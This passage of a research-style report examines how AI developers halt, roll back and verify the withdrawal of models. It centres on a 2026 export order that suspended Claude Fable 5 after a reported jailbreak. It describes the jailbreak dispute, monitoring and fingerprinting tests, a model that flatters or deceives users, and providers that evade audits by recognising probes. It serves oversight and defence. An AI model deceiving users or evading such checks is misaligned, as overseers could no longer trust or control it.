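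Blocking users in other countries would not have been enough, because US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a French engineer working in Boston as well as one in Lyon. A location filter would not have blocked the engineer in Boston, and each such case could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution.

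Other information that a developer holds doesn't show citizenship either. A payment card shows where someone banks, and a phone number shows where they bought a contract. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but anyone could lie, and checking passports for a service of that size would take far longer than an evening. For many requests, Anthropic doesn't know who the user is, because the API key identifies only the maker of the app. Every business that had built on Fable 5 would have had to check its own users' passports.

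The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 had only a small group of customers, and Anthropic knew them all by name. But those organisations also employed foreigners, and Anthropic could not tell which employee was sending a request.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely, whereas Anthropic wrote that it "must" do so. Strictly, Albergotti is right. But an operator can halt a model selectively only by attributes its gateway already records, such as customer, key, region or model name, and nationality was not one of them. To add a nationality check, Anthropic would still have had to stop the models for everyone until the check was ready. Officials had also asked for a complete takedown that afternoon, so they had little reason to complain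 that Anthropic went further than the letter required.

### What callers saw

Willison's 37th request returned a 404 ("not found") error with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." and a link to Anthropic's statement. The error arrived within about a second, while the two successful replies before it in his published log had taken four or five. That fits a gateway rejecting the request before it reached a replica.

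Anthropic did not redirect API requests to Opus 4.8, so customers had to switch themselves. Silent redirection would have been more convenient but less honest, since a business that has tested its product on one model may not want another answering its customers. A "not found" error should also be less likely than an unresponsive server to make customers' gateways retry the request elsewhere.

Notion itself switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so some people may have been using a different model without having chosen it.

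Moving users to the older model may have strained it. IsDown lists "Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8" at 02:03 UTC, four minutes after Willison lost access. Anthropic had reported the same kind of trouble with Opus 4.8 earlier that week, so the timing may be a coincidence. An operator planning a halt should still expect the substitute to receive the blocked model's traffic almost at once, particularly when the error message recommends it by name.

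### The dispute over whether to stop the model

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's version the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he added, as quoted in Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials told Politico they had imposed controls only as a last resort, after begging the company for hours to work with them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

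Anthropic objected to both the reason for the order and the process. It wrote that the jailbreak demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop all new releases by leading developers. It also complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

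The two accounts of Anthropic's response can both be true. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company who denies that it ever refused to fix a problem. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic may have been willing to work on a repair but unwilling to take the model down in the meantime. A repair within 90 minutes was hardly realistic, so in practice the government was asking Anthropic to switch the model off. The classifier that finally settled the matter was part of more than two weeks of work.

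The two sides disagree about how long officials took to reach anyone at Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be contacted. The source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The delay matters because a halt cannot begin until someone with the authority to order it has been reached.

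On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It later found that several less capable models, including a competitor's and a Chinese one, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same. These were Anthropic's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, also read the report and told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to it. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic had given her the report. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, but officials have not published evidence for that.

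The government may have had other evidence. Albergotti, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, the government had a stronger case for acting quickly than Anthropic could have known. Otherwise, it shut down a product worldwide over a weakness that competing products shared.

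One could also argue for pausing first and settling the facts later, because Anthropic could restore a suspended model but nobody could undo a cyberattack. Officials also could not easily judge in an afternoon whether the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic claimed. Sacks pressed a version of this argument, accusing a company known for prioritizing safety of putting its product first. But the argument would justify a pause after almost any report of a jailbreak, and developers receive many of them. Anthropic afterwards began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The score would reflect how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to find. An agreed score might have shortened the disagreement, though it would not have prevented it.

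The argument between the two sides delayed the halt nearly as long as carrying it out did. The order came four hours and 21 minutes after the reported ultimatum, and Anthropic then took another four hours and 38 minutes to comply.

### A return in stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan, though the two sides were negotiating again within days.

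On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which dropped the licence requirement for those organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. This solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to check which organisation a request came from. Bove puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, so Anthropic had to be ready to cut off any organisation on it again.

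Fable 5 stayed off for another five days. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense only because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own app, API and coding tools on 1 July, and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

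Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Within days some users were complaining that the model had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

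The cloud services came back unevenly. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes tests by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude. At 2:50am ET on 1 July, Fable 5 responded on Bedrock through a route that uses only American regions. A second route, meant to send requests anywhere in the world, failed every time. A separate Bedrock endpoint returned a message that the model did not exist in all five regions tested, although Bedrock's own list showed it as active in each. The tester's settings may have caused some of these failures. Still, an observer could have concluded that the model was still suspended or that everything worked, depending on whether they checked only the separate endpoint or only the list.

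Other channels reopened on 1 July. The web-hosting company Vercel restored Fable 5 to its gateway (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). A copy of GitHub's post about the model's return to Copilot, on TraeAI (2026), shows a time of 8:32pm but no time zone. Notion closed its notice at 10:08pm UTC. Netlify had marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before anyone could use the model again, perhaps because there was nothing more it could do. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* lists the 19-day suspension as the longest incident on Claude's status page in the past year.

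Zheng describes the restored Fable 5 as the same model that was available from 9 to 12 June, with only the safety classifiers changed. Anthropic must therefore have kept the weights throughout. Nothing in the published parts of the order required Anthropic to delete them, and the company was working to restore access from the first evening. AWS may have kept its copy too, since Bedrock was serving the model again within hours of the announcement. If it didn't, Anthropic would still have had time to send a new one, because even a very large model can be copied between two cloud regions in an hour and a half. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days, but it could have been running again within hours at any point.

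## Evidence from outages in other worldwide services

Anthropic took more than four hours to cut off Fable 5, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time was technically necessary. Companies that run other worldwide services have changed whole fleets much faster, sometimes by accident, and several publish accounts of these accidents with times given to the minute. The accounts are good evidence of whether a change can reach every server in seconds and what can go wrong when it does, but poor evidence of how often such changes go wrong, because companies seldom write about the ones that worked.

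### An accidental worldwide block at Google

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud began rejecting customers' requests worldwide. The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, much as a gateway does in front of a model. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from one of those customers, reprints Google's full incident report.

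Each region has its own copies of Service Control and its own database of rules. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check, releasing the code one region at a time. Nothing failed, because the code would not run until a rule used it. A rule that did so entered the system at about 10:45am Pacific Time on 12 June, with some fields mistakenly blank. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied the rule to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the faulty code to a land mine. A staged rollout can install such code in every region without triggering the fault.

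Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had shipped the new check with a "red button" to turn it off. The button was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. That rollout took about 15 minutes, while the faulty rule had spread in seconds. Google does not explain the difference, though its engineers may have deployed the button in stages to avoid making things worse.

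The outage continued after engineers turned off the check. In a shorter report, Google (2025) states that every region except us-central1, in Iowa, had recovered after two hours, and that the whole incident lasted three. Us-central1 was slowest because it is one of the larger regions, and its many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control did not wait longer after each failed attempt or add a random delay, which can keep programs from all retrying at the same moment. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and send some of the reads to other databases.

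Google had in effect halted much of its own cloud. Customers had trouble making new requests, including requests to Google's Gemini models, while existing streams and rented machines kept running. Deliberately blocking requests by model name would work similarly, and an operator could lift the block without restarting anything. Reloading a fleet is riskier, because fetching weights from a shared store or rereading conversations could cause the kind of overload that delayed recovery in us-central1.

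### Withdrawing a file that computers already have

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack for Falcon to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file made Falcon try to read a 21st item in a list that had only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for that item, so neither the tests nor several previous releases had exposed the fault. An ordinary program with this fault might only have closed, but an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

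CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time never received it, so acting quickly limited the damage. Even so, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Many of these computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised owners to restart them, preferably while connected by network cable, because a wired connection starts sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand or with a specially prepared USB drive, and an encrypted computer might also need a recovery key. For a cloud server, one method was to detach its disk, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk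 back.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers running Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation. That figure includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in service was probably lower.

Model weights installed on a customer's computers stay there after the supplier withdraws the original, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. CrowdStrike's repair was harder to deliver in one respect, because the fault disabled the connection through which the repair should have arrived. But CrowdStrike's customers badly wanted the repair, since their computers were useless without it. A withdrawn model still works, so someone who has a copy may prefer to keep it.

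### Two hours to find a bad file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and scores visitors on how likely they are to be bots, using a file of traits to look for. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines so that it could respond quickly to new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file. The file then exceeded 200 traits, the most that the software carrying the traffic could accept, and that software failed.

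The cause was hard to find because Cloudflare was changing the database gradually. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so every few minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, went down by coincidence.

The first errors on customers' traffic appeared at 11:28 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but the team was not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37. At 14:24 the team stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 it had installed an older one worldwide, which ended the main outage. Other services still needed restarting, and the last recovered at 17:06. So many customers tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel that they overloaded it from 14:40 to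 15:30.

Cloudflare could restore the old file in minutes because it had kept a copy and the file was small. An operator restoring an old model might need much longer to load it, and then face the same rush of returning users. Rolling back unstable software may also reintroduce security holes that the newer version had closed, as Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery*. Likewise, if an operator rolls back a model because it deceived users, the older version might be easier to jailbreak.

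### Staged and simultaneous change

Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all released their ordinary software in stages, but the changes that caused these outages were data or settings, which went out faster. At Cloudflare, new software had to work for employees and then for a growing share of customers, while a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after the outages, calls near-instant change useful but "rarely necessary". All three companies promised to release more of their data or settings in stages.

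Stopping a dangerous model is one of the rare cases where speed may be necessary. Suppose an operator sends a blocking order to 1% of its fleet, then to 10%, 50% and finally all of it, waiting an hour after each of the first three stages. If the order is faulty and blocks every model, the operator can catch the mistake while 99% of the fleet still works. If the order is correct, the dangerous model keeps answering 99% of its usual requests for the first hour, 90% for the second and 50% for the third, or about 2.4 hours' worth of normal traffic in total. A partial block can also stop less traffic than these percentages suggest, because the router may send rejected requests to servers that have not yet received the order.

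*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, recommends matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the problem. Google learned this during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when a risky attempt to reduce load set off further failures. By this standard, OpenAI was sensible to spread its GPT-4o rollback over a day for stability, since an outage might have been worse than another day of flattering responses. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, stopping it would justify a serious risk of an outage.

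### An off switch that people practise using

Engineers usually address this by preparing a separate off switch. Walcer and colleagues recommend a "Big Red Button" that is simple and easy to trigger. Preparing it in advance eases the conflict between caution and speed, because an operator can install and test the switch slowly, region by region, and still use it everywhere at once. For a model, one of the simplest switches is a rule that makes every gateway refuse requests that name it.

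A killswitch can itself cause an outage, as Cloudflare (2025) reported 17 days after the bad file. On 5 December, while protecting customers against a newly disclosed security flaw, its engineers used a killswitch to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the written procedure, and the killswitch had worked several times before, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that ran other rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule. Because of a bug that had existed for years, another piece of code then tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and failed.

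Cloudflare used an off switch that broke websites accounting for about 28% of its traffic. The change took about a minute to spread, and so did the reversal. Of these cases, this one shows most clearly how fast a change can spread and how dangerous an off switch can be, because Cloudflare timed the change in both directions and the off switch itself caused the damage.

| Outage | Time for the fault to spread | Time from first fault to sending the fix | Time for the fix to spread | Time to full recovery |
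|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Up to 78 minutes, as computers connected | 78 minutes | Days for crashed computers | About 99% of the usual number online after 11 days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Not published | 2 h 56 min | 6 minutes or less | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | About 1 minute | 24 minutes | About 1 minute | 25 minutes |

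Goedecke, a software engineer, considers disuse the biggest problem with killswitches, since code that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because engineers had never tested their rollback procedures. The December outage suggests that engineers should also test a killswitch on every kind of thing it might have to stop. A model developer could block a dummy model on each route, including voice calls, reserved capacity and partners' clouds. It could also use the emergency block whenever it retires a real model.

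Staff need access to the switch even when other systems are down. In both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access to 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. Google learned a similar lesson in 2017, when teams expected to manage an outage over Google's own chat and video services, even though the outage had logged millions of people out. A developer whose engineers use an AI model to run its fleet would need a way to halt that model without relying on it.

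A switch can also make people careless. Congdon (2025) suggests in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* that the Google team may have thought its red button made a gradual release of the new check unnecessary.

Some of the repairs made after these outages could weaken a halt. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it lets requests through when a check breaks. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on the last settings that worked, the same rule that could defeat a halt at PayPal's gateway. A gateway that fails open will also admit requests to a dangerous model if the check that blocks the model breaks. An operator could make that one check fail closed, though a fault in it might then block other models too. When Cloudflare has no earlier settings to use, it decides case by case whether to fail open or closed, and a model developer could do the same.

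### Where the comparison fails

The changes in the table were small files and settings, so their times are a fair guide to blocking a model but not to replacing one. The accelerators that run models are also scarce, which leaves less spare capacity for failures. Even ordinary cloud services can run short of capacity. In October 2026, part of Google's London region lost power, and the work that moved to neighbouring data centres overloaded them, according to Google Cloud's incident feed. Power returned at 8:20am local time, but engineers checked the storage systems before gradually readmitting traffic from 11:45.

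The same feed includes an outage much closer to a model rollback. On 27 February 2026, a new setting in a safety filter that all Gemini models share caused requests to fail in the United States and on the global endpoint. Monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the old setting and added capacity, and the service had fully recovered 1 hour and 58 minutes after the fault began. They did not report having to reload any model. A filter that every request passes through would be a convenient place to block a dangerous model, but a mistake there can disrupt all the other models.

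Outages are also easier to detect than bad behaviour. Cloudflare's automated test detected an outage in only three minutes because failing servers return error codes. A model that flatters or deceives people still returns answers without error codes, so the servers look healthy.

Ownership may matter most for speed. Google and Cloudflare could send commands across networks they controlled, and CrowdStrike could send files to its customers' computers without asking each time. A developer that sells its model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft depends on three competing companies, and none of them is likely to let an outsider change its whole network in seconds.

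## Tests from outside: checking that a model is really gone

Anyone with a customer account, whether a developer, a journalist or a regulator, can request a withdrawn model by name. One refusal is weak evidence that the model is gone, because the next request may reach a server that never received the order to withdraw it. The tester therefore has to decide how many refusals are enough.

### How many probes to send

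A probe is a test request for the withdrawn model. Suppose that a share *p* of requests still reaches the model, and that the router chooses a server for each request independently. One probe then misses the model with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* probes all miss it with probability:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a tenth of requests still get through, 29 probes give the tester a 95% chance of catching the leak. If 1% get through, the tester needs 299 probes, and if 0.1% do, 2,995. The number of probes needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*, the share of requests that get through. By the same rule, a tester who gets 1,000 refusals and no answers can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.3%.

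However many test requests are refused, they can't prove that the model has stopped answering entirely, and on a large service even a small leak matters. If a model used to handle 100 million requests a day, a leak of 0.1% would let through 100,000 a day.

Probing also takes time. Willison sent Fable 5 one message a minute, and at that rate it takes about five hours to collect 299 refusals. A tester can go faster but may need several accounts, because providers usually limit how many requests each customer can send.

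### Probes that all go to the same place

The formula fails when probes don't reach servers independently. Suppose sticky routing has attached 1% of conversations to a leftover server. A tester who sends 299 messages in one conversation has a 1% chance of finding that server, not 95%. Spreading 300 messages over 30 conversations gives only 30 independent probes, which can rule out a leftover share of about 10% but not one much smaller. Every probe should therefore open a new session, preferably over a new connection.

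Regional routing can hide a leak. If a partner forgot to block the model in Singapore, a tester whose requests always run in Virginia could send a million probes without finding the leak. The tester has to sample each combination of region and sales channel separately. With 20 regions and four channels, 299 probes per combination come to 23,920.

Outsiders can't probe access tied to a specific account, such as reserved capacity or a privately tuned copy. When Mythos 5 returned for a list of approved organisations, probes from anyone else would still have failed.

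A tester should also put random text in each probe so that a gateway can't reply with a stored answer. Repeating the test over several days makes sense because recovery software can restart a replica after a clean result.

### When the name still answers

Any answer after a halt is a warning sign, but after a rollback the alias still returns answers, so the tester has to work out which version produced them. The same problem arises when an operator redirects requests for a withdrawn model to a substitute.

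Asking a model to identify itself is not much use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to several open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The models typically gave their family name and developer, but answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Telling a model in the system prompt that it was Llama usually made it say so. Two versions of GPT-4o would presumably both have called themselves GPT-4o, so the question would not have told them apart.

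Checking for identical answers fails too. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next token, which should give the same text every time. They sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different hardware and serving software produce slightly different numbers, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

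Testers therefore compare many answers with a two-sample statistical test. They collect reference answers while the model is known to be running, send the same prompts later, and measure how far the two sets of answers differ. Chance alone will produce some difference, so they conclude that something has changed only if the difference is larger than a threshold that chance would exceed, say, 5% of the time.

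In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model to pick red, blue or green, 100 times before a rollback and 100 times after it.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Expected in each set if nothing changed | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

The tester then applies Pearson's chi-squared test. For each of the six counts, the tester squares the difference from the expected number and divides by the expected number. The first result is (60 − 50)² ÷ 50 = 2, and the six results add up to 10.8. If nothing had changed, a table of this size would give a total above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the tester rejects the idea that the same model produced both sets in the same way.

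Testers have to collect the reference answers before the model is withdrawn, or they will have nothing to compare later answers with. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that 5,000 reference answers cost between 6 and 96 cents for the four models they priced. Even the three days that Fable 5 was on the market would have been long enough to collect them.

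For a rollback, it is best to have reference answers from both the bad version and the restored one. If the new answers differ from the bad version's, much of the traffic has probably moved, but a fleet that is only 80% restored might also pass that check. Comparing the new answers with the restored version's is stricter, because any difference could come from servers still running the bad version.

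### How well the tests work

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that works on ordinary prose. It compares two sets of answers by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and counting the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is the average agreement within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two. If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero.

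With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test typically caught 77.4% of cases in which a compressed or watermarked version had replaced one of five open models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A failed test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The company did not see the results before publication.

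Successive versions of a model are harder to tell apart than unrelated models. Using a variant of the test that compared characters, Gao and colleagues caught every swap between different model families, but only 76% of swaps between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 76% rate is more relevant to rollbacks, which normally involve two versions of one model.

A half-finished rollback is even harder to detect, because users get a mixture of answers from both models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from a compressed copy, Gao's test flagged a change about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an unchanged model. A compressed copy is unusually similar to the original, so an earlier version might be easier to detect.

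Miao and colleagues use the chi-squared test from the example, with five simple questions that ask a model to pick from a set. They combine the five results so that one strong difference can raise an alarm. They tested 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, and the test clearly separated the two models in nearly every pairing. In simulations, it could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute, with a typical error below two percentage points when each question had 500 answers. That would be accurate enough to follow a rollback from 10% to 90%, but not to confirm that the withdrawn model had stopped serving the last 1% of requests.

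*API-TAIL* (2026), by Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes the test best suited to finding leftovers. The tester runs a trusted copy of the claimed model and scores how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Differences in providers' settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a general shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, since even a few answers from another model should stand out.

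The test did well overall but poorly in the case that matters in a rollback. Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with answers from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time for short answers and 69% for longer ones. Doubling the requests raised these figures to 62% and 93%. But when the older model's answers came from its developer's own platform, the test on longer answers detected the mixture at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, though a developer could use it to check a partner's endpoint for a closed model.

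| Source | What the test had to catch | Requests per test | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked versions of 5 open models | 250 | 77.4% (median) | Set at 5% |
| Cai and colleagues | 20% of answers from a compressed copy, using Gao's test | Not given | About 5% | Set at 5% |
| Miao and colleagues | Complete replacement among 16 models | 250 | Over 99.5% of verdicts correct, for each of 4 models studied closely | Included in the verdicts |
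| *API-TAIL* | 10% of answers from another model | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints |

These percentages can't be ranked against one another, because the tests had different things to catch.

Harmless changes can also cause false alarms. When Miao and colleagues changed the system prompt on an endpoint still serving the right DeepSeek model, for instance to ask for direct answers or lowercase letters, the test wrongly rejected the endpoint in at least 99% of audits. After a withdrawal, a tester could easily mistake a new system prompt for a new model. *KBF* (2026) is an attempt to avoid this by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which a change of style should affect less. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses cost by describing a way to estimate how much an endpoint's answers reveal before deciding how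 many to buy.

### Continuous monitoring

A tester who monitors an endpoint all the time has a record from before the change and doesn't need to know when to start, but constant monitoring has to be cheap. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities for one token of output. An hourly test of this kind would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

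They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so nobody knows how many were real. But in laboratory tests on 290 slightly altered models, the method distinguished altered models from originals better than Gao's test did, and could detect a single step of further training.

A monitor like this should show a rollback as a return to the earlier values, which is more informative than a change alone. It would be slow to confirm an emergency halt, though, because it compares one day's readings with the next day's. It also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025.

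Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. A model gives every token a score *z* and chooses it with a probability proportional to *e^(z/T)*, where *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose that two tokens have equal scores and *T* is 0.01, so the model picks each half the time. If an update raises one score by 0.02, that token becomes *e²*, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, and the model picks it 88% of the time. If one token had already led by a full point, the model would have picked it almost every time both before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change.

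To find such prompts, the tester sends random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any whose answers differ. For most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. A new chip or compiler can also change the answers, so an alarm is not proof that a particular model is gone.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Resellers make model names even less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, so a developer withdrawing a model might not know whom to contact.

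Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends prepared questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a library of known models. The answers matched the wrong model at 11 of the 24 endpoints. Two resellers' "Gemini 2.0 Flash" matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On test endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

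The GPT-5 match may still be wrong. On a hard mathematics exam, those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, much closer than expected for such a small model. A fingerprinting tool can only return models in its library, so it is better at showing that something is wrong than at identifying the substitute.

A reseller that forwards requests to the developer loses access to a model when the developer blocks it, but the reseller can then sell a cheaper model under the same name. An answer under a withdrawn model's name is therefore weak evidence that the model is still available, until someone compares it with reference answers. A reseller could also offer a withdrawn open model under a new name, and a tester who searched only for the old name would miss it.

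A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar test questions to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. A provider hiding a withdrawn model could instead refuse requests that look like probes while still serving it to trusted customers. Tests are harder to recognise when they use varied, ordinary prompts sent from customers' real accounts.

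### Evidence that the weights are gone

All of these tests detect a model by its answers, so they can show that somebody is serving it but not that its weights no longer exist. During most of Fable 5's suspension, a public probe would have found nothing, although Anthropic still had the weights. Evidence of deletion has to come from inside the organisations that held the copies.

**Hardware attestation** is the method researchers have tested furthest. Some processors can run software in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read or alter, and can sign a statement of what they have loaded, including a hash of the weights. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B this way on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 requests at once, the system produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. These slowdowns are modest, at least for a small model on a single GPU.

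Attestation proves what a particular machine is running, but confirming a withdrawal requires proof that no machine is running the model. The operator would have to produce a signed statement for every server and convince the auditor that the list of servers was complete. Even then, the statements would not cover a copy of the model stored on a disk. The auditor would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

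None of these studies tried the other methods on a withdrawn model, so the case for them is based only on how they work. Destroying the encryption keys is the most attractive for a large fleet, because destroying one key can make thousands of copies unreadable at once. Storage engineers already erase encrypted disks this way. For a model, the difficulty is proving that nobody kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. Attestation could help, but only if the developer sets it up before unprotected copies spread, so that the key is released only to sealed machines whose software never writes the decrypted weights to disk.

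A custodian's logs can show who read the weights, who copied them and when somebody ordered their deletion. They are more convincing if another organisation stores them, because the custodian then can't quietly rewrite them. AWS could, for example, send Anthropic a running record of access to the Claude weights on Bedrock without revealing any customer's prompts. The logs still wouldn't include copies made outside the system they cover.

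An inspector with administrator access could search the disks and backups directly. A terabyte of weights is harder to overlook than a document. The inspector could also load a suspicious file and compare its answers with the reference set, which would catch a slightly altered copy that a hash search misses. This would not work if the file were encrypted or stored on a disk in another building. Inspection can therefore support a claim that the model was deleted at a named site, but not that it was deleted worldwide.

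Developers may want to keep the weights anyway, in case they need them to investigate what went wrong, answer a court or restore the model later. The useful assurance is then that nobody can run the model without permission. Splitting the decryption key between the developer and an outside body would provide that assurance better than a promise of deletion.

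## What withdrawal costs the people who depend on a model

Before withdrawing a model, a developer has to weigh the danger of leaving it running against the harm to people who rely on it. That harm is hard to measure because most of the evidence comes from news reports and public complaints. People who quickly switch to another model have little reason to contact a journalist or complain publicly, so the evidence probably overstates the harm to a typical user.

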